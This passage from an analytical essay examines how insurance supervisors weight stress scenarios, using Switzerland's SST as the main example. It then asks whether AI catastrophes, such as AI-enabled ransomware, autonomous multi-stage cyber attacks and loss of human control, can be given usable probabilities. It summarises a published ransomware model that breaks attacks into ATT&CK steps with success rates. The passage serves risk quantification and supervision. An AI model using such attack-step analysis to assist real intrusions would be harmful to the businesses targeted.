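| 0.5% and 10% | 30 |
| 0.5% and 2% | 197 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 595 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 747 |

A few decades of experience can therefore reveal a wild overestimate of a scenario's probability. That much experience can also distinguish a probability of 2% from one of 10%, though the difference has a fairly small effect on capital. It is not enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%, which changes expected shortfall by about CHF 100 million.

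The calculation also assumes that the probability stays the same over 595 years, a period reaching back to 1431. The Federal Office of Private Insurance similarly accepted the phrase "century event" for meteorite impacts, whose frequency doesn't change much over 100 years, but not for avalanche damage, which increases as people build more in the mountains. According to an account of Filipovic and Cambou's work, historical records are unlikely to cover even the 200 years implied by a 99.5% standard.

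Pooling several companies' data helps with events that strike one company at a time, such as a bus accident, but not with a pandemic. Data from 60 insurers for the same year still cover only one year of pandemic history.

A supervisor could also test the list as a whole. The fixed weights for a non-life insurer add up to 4.2%, and it would take about 67 quiet years to favour this total over one twice as large. That is far fewer than 595, but the total could pass the test even if one weight were far too high and another far too low.

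### The 2006 scenarios and what happened next

Counting events over so few years can reveal very little about whether a scenario's weight is right. Comparing the scenario with a real crisis can still show whether the supervisor correctly anticipated how losses would arise.

The financial distress scenario, with a weight of 0.5%, combined a 30% fall in shares and property with a sharp rise in interest rates and a wave of cancelled policies. Swiss share prices fell by about a third in 2008, close to the scenario's 30%. Investments were also the main source of damage to insurers. The Swiss Insurance Association's *Annual Report 2008/09* (2009) describes good results in the insurance business but balance sheets hurt by the capital markets. Swiss Re's *2008 Annual Report* lists net realised investment losses of CHF 9.5 billion, up from CHF 0.7 billion in 2007.

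But interest rates fell in 2008, and lower rates increase the present value of the fixed payments a life insurer has promised decades ahead. The scenario therefore moved rates in the wrong direction for what may be such an insurer's largest exposure. It also left out asset-backed securities and structured products. FINMA's account of the crisis up to early 2008 places the worst damage in the stock market but describes the eventual losses on these investments as still unknown.

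In 2022, shares fell and interest rates rose, as in the scenario, although Swiss markets moved less. Reinsurers earned only CHF 0.5 billion that year, according to The Swiss Times' *Swiss insurance companies significantly increase profit in 2023*. Yet the average SST ratio, which compares available with required capital, fell by 16 percentage points to 254% in 2023, so it must have been about 270% before then. Higher rates probably helped by reducing the present value of long-term obligations. If so, much of the harm in the 2006 scenario would have to come from the cancellations and the fall in asset prices, and the rise in rates would partly offset it for some insurers.

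COVID-19 provided a test of the pandemic scenario. The disease was the main cause of 9,294 deaths in Switzerland in 2020 (Federal Statistical Office, *Cause of death statistics 2020*, 2022), and 5,957 people died from it in 2021 (Federal Statistical Office, *In 2021, 5957 persons in Switzerland died from COVID-19*, 2023). The two years' deaths total 36% of the scenario's 42,000, even though the population was larger than the scenario's.

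The ages of the victims differed even more. In the scenario, about 24,700 of the dead (59%) are under 65, compared with 312 (3%) in 2020. A life insurer mostly pays death benefits for people of working age, so for the insurer the scenario is about 80 times as deadly as the first year of COVID-19.

The insurance claims also differed from those the 2006 scenario would suggest. The Swiss Insurance Association's *Swiss insurance industry proves to be stable* (2021) estimates that insurers paid about CHF 1 billion for COVID-19 losses in Switzerland. Most of this was for business interruption, with substantial claims for travel, legal and credit insurance. The scenario covers illness, deaths, lost working days and market movements, but not government closures of restaurants or borders. An insurer that followed it closely could have calculated a large loss from deaths and none from closed businesses.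 However, FOPI asked companies for a detailed discussion of indirect effects, so an insurer could have added closures itself.

The scenario's financial assumptions were also out of date. The supervisor had allowed insurers to assume that Swiss interest rates would not become negative, but the Swiss National Bank's policy rate had been below zero for five years when COVID-19 arrived. FINMA's *Swiss insurance market* (2021) reports that insurers' total profits fell by 51% in 2020, to CHF 7.5 billion. This fall did not come close to threatening the industry's solvency.

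Whether these events support the 1% weight depends on which pandemics it covers. The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in 2009, so there have been two pandemics since the table appeared. If the weight covers any pandemic, it looks too low, because an annual probability of 1% gives only a 1.7% chance of two or more in 20 years. If it covers only pandemics with at least 42,000 Swiss deaths, none has occurred. The chance of that was 82% under a 1% weight, so the record is consistent with 1%, but also with almost any lower weight.

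The weights on historical market crises are harder to interpret as frequencies of a class of events. The supervisor gave a weight of 0.1% to each of six crises, from the 1987 crash to the fall in shares in 2000. The total of 0.6% implies one such crisis every 167 years, but all six happened within 14 years. The weights make more sense as small additions to models that already include market crashes, but counting crises can't show how large an addition a model needs.

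### The scenario loss is uncertain too

Even if a scenario's weight is correct, the size of the loss still has to be estimated. Siemsen and Vilsmeier (2018), in *On a quest for robustness*, measured how much this estimate can depend on the choice of model. Working at the German central bank, they ran one recession scenario for more than 1,500 German banks. In that scenario, German output falls by 1.9% in the first year and 2.8% in the second, and share prices fall by 31% in the first year.

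They had to translate the recession into default probabilities for loans in 13 industry groups. They had ten economic variables, such as unemployment and house prices, but only 38 quarters of default data, starting in 2008. Many combinations of variables fit such a short record about equally well, so for each group they examined 10,000 statistical models, each with at most four explanatory terms.

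In one group, the models' predictions for the change in default probability ranged from −90% to +7,000%. In 7 of the 13 groups, at least half of the models predicted fewer defaults in the recession. A good fit to past data did not prevent this. In one of these 7 groups, the typical model explained 73% of past variation, but the median prediction was an 85% fall in defaults.

Siemsen and Vilsmeier then removed models that failed statistical tests or had implausible relationships, such as fewer defaults when unemployment rises. In the example group, this narrowed the range to between +20% and +500%, so a default probability that started at 2.5% could rise to between 3% and 15%. Expected loan losses in their calculation are proportional to default probabilities, so the highest remaining loss prediction is five times the lowest.

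A further filter compares each model with a benchmark from the theory of credit risk. It narrowed the range of increases in default probability to between 60% and 150%, giving final probabilities of 4% to 6.25%. Across the banks, it reduced the median fall in the capital ratio from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and the total capital shortfall by 70%.

The last filter makes the results more consistent, but its width is a judgment. Siemsen and Vilsmeier set it so that at least one model survived in every group, and they note that a tighter setting would bring the results closer to the benchmark. Agreement among the surviving models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark is right. A recession is also one of the easier scenarios, because banks have some data on defaults in bad years, while nobody has a comparable record for a dirty bomb.

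For the example insurer, the scenario loss can matter more than the weight. If the loss is CHF 500 million and the weight is between 0.2% and 1%, expected shortfall is between CHF 319 million and CHF 503 million. If the weight is 0.5% and the loss is between CHF 200 million and CHF 1,000 million, also a fivefold range, expected shortfall is between CHF 279 million and CHF 645 million.

### Choosing the weight openly

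A supervisor can admit that a weight is a policy setting, like a speed limit, and not an estimate that could be true or false. Cambou and Filipović, who criticise the Swiss weights as subjective, concede that fixed scenarios have advantages. Every company faces the same scenarios, and outsiders can read their full definition. The supervisor also avoids the risk of choosing a wrong probability distribution for the underlying quantities.

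They also warn that scenarios and weights can be unjustified, and that changing them from year to year could substantially alter capital requirements across the industry. Raising the weight from 0.5% to 1% would require the example insurer to hold CHF 108 million more capital. If capital costs 6% a year, the increase would cost CHF 6.5 million annually, part of which policyholders would probably pay.

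I think the comparison with a speed limit is only half right. A government can set a sensible limit because it can use data from thousands of accidents a year to estimate the effect of lowering it. To judge whether the extra capital is worth CHF 6.5 million a year, the supervisor needs to know how many insolvencies it would prevent, which depends on how often the scenario happens. Calling the weight a policy choice is more honest than presenting it as an estimate, but the supervisor still needs to estimate that frequency to choose the weight well.

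### Using a range

The supervisor could instead publish results for several weights. A reader who saw CHF 293 million at 0.1% and CHF 580 million at 2% would understand the insurer's position much better than one who saw only CHF 395 million at 0.5%.

A capital rule, however, has to produce a pass or a fail. If the supervisor uses the top of the range, people will argue about where the top should be, and insurers will have good reason to lobby over it. Experts may not agree on a narrow range either. In banks' scenarios, the frequency of large losses differed 76-fold between the 25th and 75th percentiles, even after adjusting for size.

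Averaging the probabilities is more principled. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right should use 0.55% for the coming year, because that is the overall probability of the event. Expected shortfall is then CHF 407 million, slightly more than the CHF 398 million from averaging the two capital figures.

The average depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the lower one were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the weight would fall only from 0.55% to 0.505%. Dividing the lower estimate by ten therefore changes the weight little, unless the supervisor also becomes more confident in that estimate. The supervisor still has to decide how much credence to give each view.

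### Keeping two requirements side by side

Another option is to keep the scenario separate from the loss distribution. The insurer must have enough capital to cover the expected shortfall of its ordinary model and, as a separate test, enough to survive each prescribed scenario. For the example insurer, the model requires CHF 266.5 million and the scenario requires CHF 500 million, so it needs the larger of the two, CHF 500 million.

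Under the survival rule, nobody has to state a weight, and managers can easily see which scenario determines the requirement. But each requirement is the same as aggregation would produce at some weight. For the first insurer, the requirement of CHF 500 million corresponds to a weight of 0.98%. For a second insurer with the same ordinary risks but a scenario loss of CHF 300 million, the rule requires CHF 300 million, which corresponds to a weight of 0.43%. The supervisor would thus unintentionally treat the same event as more than twice as likely for the first insurer as for the second.

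Separate requirements also don't account for scenario losses combined with other losses. With exactly CHF 500 million, the first insurer would still become insolvent in half of the years in which the scenario happens, because its other business would add to the loss. A scenario that costs CHF 250 million would not change the requirement, however often it happens, but aggregation would raise the requirement from CHF 266.5 million to about CHF 391 million if the scenario happened once in 20 years.

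The survival rule is most useful where people agree that firms should withstand an event and disagree only about how often it happens. The same disagreement can arise again over how severe to make the event, as with the Federal Reserve's recession scenario.

### Finding the break-even weight

The supervisor can also calculate the break-even weight, at which the decision changes. If the example insurer has CHF 350 million of capital, its expected shortfall reaches that amount at a weight of about 0.32%, or once in 310 years. The supervisor then needs to decide only whether the scenario happens more often than that.

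| Available capital (CHF million) | Break-even weight | Once in about |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.13% | 790 years |
| 350 | 0.32% | 310 years |
| 400 | 0.52% | 190 years |
| 500 | 0.98% | 100 years |

An expert who puts the scenario's probability at 0.5% and another who puts it at 1% will agree that CHF 350 million is too little, without waiting 595 years to find out who is right. An expert who can't choose between once in 100 years and once in 200 may still be quite sure that the event happens more often than once in 310.

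The method doesn't help when credible estimates lie on both sides of the line. It would take about 995 quiet years to favour 0.2% over 0.5% by 20 to 1, longer than it would take to favour 0.5% over 1%. A single event is also weak evidence. If the true frequency were 0.32%, the chance of at least one event in a century would still be 27%, so one pandemic like that of 1918–19 in the past 100 years or so would not prove that the weight is above the line.

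The break-even weight also depends on the scenario loss. With capital of CHF 350 million, it is 0.53% if the scenario costs CHF 400 million and 0.11% if it costs CHF 1,000 million. An insurer that wants to pass can argue for a smaller loss instead of a lower probability, so the supervisor should ask for the break-even weight at several loss estimates.

With more than one scenario, each break-even weight depends on the weights of the others. If the insurer's distribution already includes a different CHF 500 million scenario at 0.2%, the break-even weight for the new one falls from 0.32% to 0.12%. For a list as long as the Swiss one, the supervisor would have to find all the combinations of weights at which the insurer just passes, and experts would have to judge whether the true combination lies above or below them. This is harder than answering a single yes-or-no question, but may still be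 easier than agreeing on a dozen exact probabilities.

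## Can AI catastrophe scenarios be given usable weights?

To add an AI catastrophe to a list like the Swiss one, a supervisor would need its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. Researchers have come closest to estimating these for AI-assisted cyber attacks by criminals or governments, because there are some records of similar attacks without AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that even for these attacks, early estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgment, as the US nuclear regulator's estimates for power plants do.

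### A ransomware attack in steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray works at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful one. To estimate the chance of success, the team splits an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

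One model covers gangs of about ten people that break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their computers and demand a ransom. The table gives the estimates for gangs that get no useful help from AI. Each percentage is the chance that a gang completes a step, given that it completed the previous one. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Estimate | Low | Most likely | High |
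|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in through a web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
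| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the victim's systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Obtaining a ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps before the ransom gives a 6.4% chance of success. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would therefore succeed about 128 times, and about 38 of the victims would pay. This calculation is a shortcut. Murray and colleagues instead draw random values from each range many times and look at the whole spread of results. They also left out evading security software as a separate step because the other steps already included its effect.

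The estimate of ten gangs comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with 700 affiliates, the groups that use ransomware supplied by its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of what was left got in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs. For the number of attempts a year, they chose 200, after estimating 150 from the gangs' working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from a guess that a gang needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated.

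If the errors in these estimates are independent and each range is roughly lognormal, the 90% range for the number of successful attacks spans a factor of about 125. The number of gangs contributes more to this uncertainty than all the other estimates together. A reliable count of the gangs would help more than better data on how often a gang manages to run its malicious code.

### What AI does to the estimates

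To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered ten factors in the ransomware model at five levels of AI ability. The levels correspond to tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws. For each factor at each level, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set.

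The experts disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than about the success of individual steps. The average increase in risk was above the range containing the middle half of the simulated results, so a few very high values largely determined it. One expert's value was a third of the figure without AI, which may have been a mistake.

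Collecting fifty estimates from each expert for one scenario took a lot of time, so the team used five simulated experts, all run on the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. If a supervisor had to choose between scenario weights that far apart, say 0.05% and 0.5% for a loss of CHF 500 million, the example insurer's expected shortfall would be CHF 280 million at the lower weight and CHF 395 million at the higher.

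The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the modelled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The modelled risk fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. A supervisor would be wrong to read this as evidence that AI makes espionage safer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the AI systems they studied are now more than a year old.

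Even accurate results from these models would not provide scenario weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the method's output as uncertainty ranges for expected annual damage, but capital depends on the chance of an exceptionally bad year. An average of CHF 10 million a year could come from losing CHF 10 million every year, which would raise the example insurer's expected shortfall by CHF 10 million, or from losing CHF 2,000 million once in 200 years, which would raise it by about CHF 878 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

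### What the EU asks developers to estimate

AI developers face a similar task in the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models and the large-scale harms they might cause, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

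CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process in which a developer writes scenarios for each risk it has identified and models how they might unfold after release. The developer tests the AI model with benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much the model helps people do harmful things. It then estimates the probability and severity of every identified risk, taking account of what it learns once people are using the model.

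The chapter generally calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods but allows a simpler one if it conclusively rules out the risk. It does not require a numerical probability, so a developer can use a qualitative score or a word such as "unlikely". That word would be nearly useless for capital purposes, since one reader might take it to mean 0.1% a year and another 10%.

The Code also has no common list of scenarios with common weights, and no formula that turns a developer's estimate into a requirement. This lets a developer describe its own model in detail that a fixed list could not capture. But the developer has a reason to prefer a low estimate, since a high one could delay a profitable release. Banks had the same kind of incentive when they estimated the frequency of their own frauds.

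### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by changing the wording of their policies. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

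Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policy wording doesn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that companies use AI to write marketing material and screen job applicants. AI may therefore play some part in many ordinary claims, and Lyons expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

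The outcome of those disputes can matter as much to an insurer's capital as the probability of the event. Suppose an AI-enabled attack has a yearly probability of 0.5% and would cost the example insurer CHF 500 million if its policies cover the damage. The insurer's expected shortfall is CHF 395 million without an exclusion and CHF 266.5 million with one that is certain to hold. If the courts are equally likely to uphold or reject the exclusion, and their decision applies to every policy at once, expected shortfall is CHF 332 million. The insurer therefore needs a probability for the court's decision as well as for the attack.

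An exclusion shifts the loss from the insurer to its customers. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the retreat could discourage companies from using AI, and proposes government measures to develop an AI insurance market.

No insurance supervisor appears to have included a catastrophe caused by AI in a stress test by early December 2026. The nearest concern among financial supervisors is that AI companies could lose much of their market value. Noonan (2026), in *Top UK Regulator Says Banks Are Trimming AI Risk as Alarm Grows*, reports that British banks had begun to reduce their exposure to the sector. A supervisor could study that risk with an ordinary market scenario, since prices could fall without an AI system doing any damage.

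### From expert estimates to yearly rates

Probability estimates for the worst outcomes vary widely. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. In the debate that followed, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

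Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These are hard to compare because Amodei's figure is for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term but gave no number (Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026)).

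A capital rule needs a yearly probability. If someone gives a probability P for a period of T years and the risk is the same in each year, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% has no stated period. It would mean 1% to 2.2% a year over ten years, but 0.14% to 0.3% a year over the 75 years to 2100.

Two sets of estimates have a clear end date. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 people who work on catastrophic risks gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them probably chose that work because they were already worried.

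The last column of the table shows the example insurer's expected shortfall if an insurable event costing CHF 500 million had the same yearly rate.

| Who | Stated chance | Yearly rate | Expected shortfall (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1.05% | Over 511 |
| People working on catastrophic risks, median | 25% before 2100 | 0.38% | 366 |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 277 |
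| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 268 |

The highest yearly rate is more than 200 times the lowest. With CHF 300 million of capital, the insurer would fail at the two higher rates and pass at the two lower ones. Extinction is not an insurable loss, since nobody would be left to make a claim and no amount of capital would help, so these results only show how much the estimates disagree.

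The constant-rate assumption is also doubtful. The 59 respondents' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033, so many of them probably expect the danger to be concentrated in particular years. If half of their 25% probability fell within a single decade, the rate would be about 1.25% a year in that decade and 0.19% a year in the other decades. An insurer needs the rate for the coming year, which can't be derived from a forecast for the whole century.

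### Attackers respond to defences

Smaller AI-enabled disasters are insurable in principle, but they may differ from the risks supervisors have weighted before. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), cyber attackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models built on past data soon go out of date.

Suppose better security software halves the chance that a gang can run its malicious code, from 50% to 25%. In the ransomware model, successful attacks then fall from 128 to 64 a year. But if the gangs make 400 attempts a year instead of 200, which is within the range Murray and colleagues consider plausible, the number returns to 128. An insurer that lowered the scenario's weight as soon as its customers bought the software could be setting it too low.

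Attackers may also abandon a step that the model treats as essential. The ransomware gang Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting data, but it increasingly only steals. Without the encryption step, the chance of technical success rises from 6.4% to 8%, although victims may be less willing to pay. Defenders can change their methods too. Murray and colleagues left out most of these responses, so the model could also overstate the risk.

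Terrorists also adapt, and the Swiss supervisor still gave terrorism a weight of 0.5%, so adaptation is no reason to refuse to set a weight. But adaptation makes a long quiet period weaker evidence of low risk than it would be for hailstorms, because the attackers may have been preparing something else.

### The risk can change within a year

Swiss capital requirements cover a 12-month period, and FINMA publishes its scenarios months before insurers report, so a weight has to stay roughly right for more than a year. This is fairly easy for many insured risks.

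The number of recorded software flaws shows how much can change in that time. By mid-November 2026, official bodies had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws since January, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the count to the security company VulnCheck, which believes that researchers used AI to find most of the flaws. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

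VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. At an exploited share of 1.4%, that implies about 35,000 recorded flaws. If the November total uses the same definition, another 65,000 followed in four and a half months, and the monthly pace rose from about 6,000 to over 14,000. The exploited share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

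An insurer could read these figures in several ways. Suppose it gave a large cyber attack a weight of 0.5% at the end of 2025 and then adjusted it in proportion to one indicator. The table assumes that recorded flaws doubled and that the half-year shares applied to each whole year.

| Indicator | Change | New weight | Expected shortfall (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | +100% | 1% | 503 |
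| Exploited flaws | +47% | 0.74% | 451 |
| Share of flaws exploited | −26% | 0.37% | 362 |

The number of exploited flaws is probably the best of the three indicators, since it is closest to actual damage. When researchers find and report a flaw, companies can often fix it before an attack. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited only 14, or 1.3%. But one exploited flaw in a widely used program can cause more harm than hundreds of others, so even this count is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

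New kinds of attack cause a deeper problem because they can make a model's list of attack steps out of date. An insurer can update a probability every quarter, but if the list of steps is out of date, the insurer needs a new model. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the main threat changed in less than a year from AI that assists individual hackers to autonomous agents that carry out multi-stage attacks.

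### One failure can affect many firms

Insurers can cover car accidents cheaply because most drivers don't crash on the same day. Losses at companies that use the same AI model may be less independent, because a flaw in the model or an attack on its provider could hit many of them at once. VulnCheck already reports attacks on AI agents and on tools for building AI models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of an AI-related loss of CHF 1 million. The average total loss is CHF 10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the expected shortfall is about CHF 19 million. Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a shared AI model that fails once in 200 years, causing a loss at all 1,000 companies. The average total loss is still about CHF 10 million, but the expected shortfall is about CHF 506 million.

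If the shared model instead accounts for a twentieth of the risk and fails once in 2,000 years, the expected shortfall is about CHF 68 million. The individual companies' claims would look almost the same in all three cases until the shared model failed. An insurer that fitted its loss distribution to those claims could easily miss most of the risk.

This is a good reason to use a scenario. Insurers already do something similar for fire when they look for the 200-metre circle with the most insured value. For AI, they could look for the provider that their most valuable group of customers depends on, and estimate the loss if its model failed. They would first need to know which models their customers use, including those inside software from other suppliers. They would still need a weight for the scenario, and pooling claims data would help as little with that as it does for a pandemic.

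### Some losses exceed any capital

The Swiss formula can give a capital figure for a loss of any size, but the figure may not be useful. Suppose an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would leave the example insurer with claims of CHF 100 billion, and that such an attack happens once in 10,000 years. Adding this scenario would raise expected shortfall from CHF 266.5 million to about CHF 1,264 million. The insurer would need nearly CHF 1 billion more capital, and its total capital would still cover only 1.3% of the claims.

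The extra capital would help the insurer withstand smaller losses, but would do almost nothing for its customers after the attack. Payment limits, government support and measures to prevent the attack would probably all be more useful in such a scenario. Several governments already support private insurance against terrorism because insurers could not bear the largest possible losses.

A pandemic or an earthquake can also exceed an insurer's capital, but an unusually large share of the concern about AI is about the very worst outcomes. A weight can be useful in setting an insurer's capital for a failure that would cost it CHF 500 million. It has no sensible role in setting capital for an event that would destroy the financial system or kill most people, though it may still help a government decide how much to spend on prevention.

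### Why state a weight anyway?

An insurer that leaves AI-enabled disasters out of its loss distribution and adds no scenario for them has in effect given them a weight of zero. That weight is also a judgment, and probably the least defensible one if the insurer has sold policies that might cover the damage. Replacing zero with a rough 0.1% would at least give critics a specific number to dispute.

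Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing their estimates. With numerical estimates, experts can identify exactly where they disagree, which they can't do if one calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate". For example, someone might accept every step in the ransomware model but think that 80% of the gangs use both theft and encryption, instead of 40%. That would double the estimated number of gangs to about 20 and raise successful attacks to about 256 a year. The disagreement is about an observable fact, so better data on ransomware gangs could reduce it.

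Stated probabilities would also help with decisions about AI models themselves. AI companies typically test whether a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability and, if it has, apply a planned set of protections. Murray and colleagues object that this procedure doesn't show how much the protections reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* similarly argues for quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when they are approaching one.

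The main danger is that people will treat a rough number as a measurement. An official weight of 0.5% could spread from one rulebook to another, as earlier capital parameters have, until few people remembered that it began as a guess. A supervisor can reduce this danger by publishing the weight's assumptions, range of estimates and expiry date. For AI scenarios, expiry after a few months may be more sensible than after a year.

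A supervisor also doesn't need an exact weight if all credible estimates are on the same side of the break-even weight. Suppose a failure at a major AI provider would stop thousands of businesses for several days, and the break-even frequency for an insurer is once in 310 years. One expert might expect such a failure once in 20 years and another once in 100 years, but both would conclude that the insurer needs more capital or less exposure to that provider.
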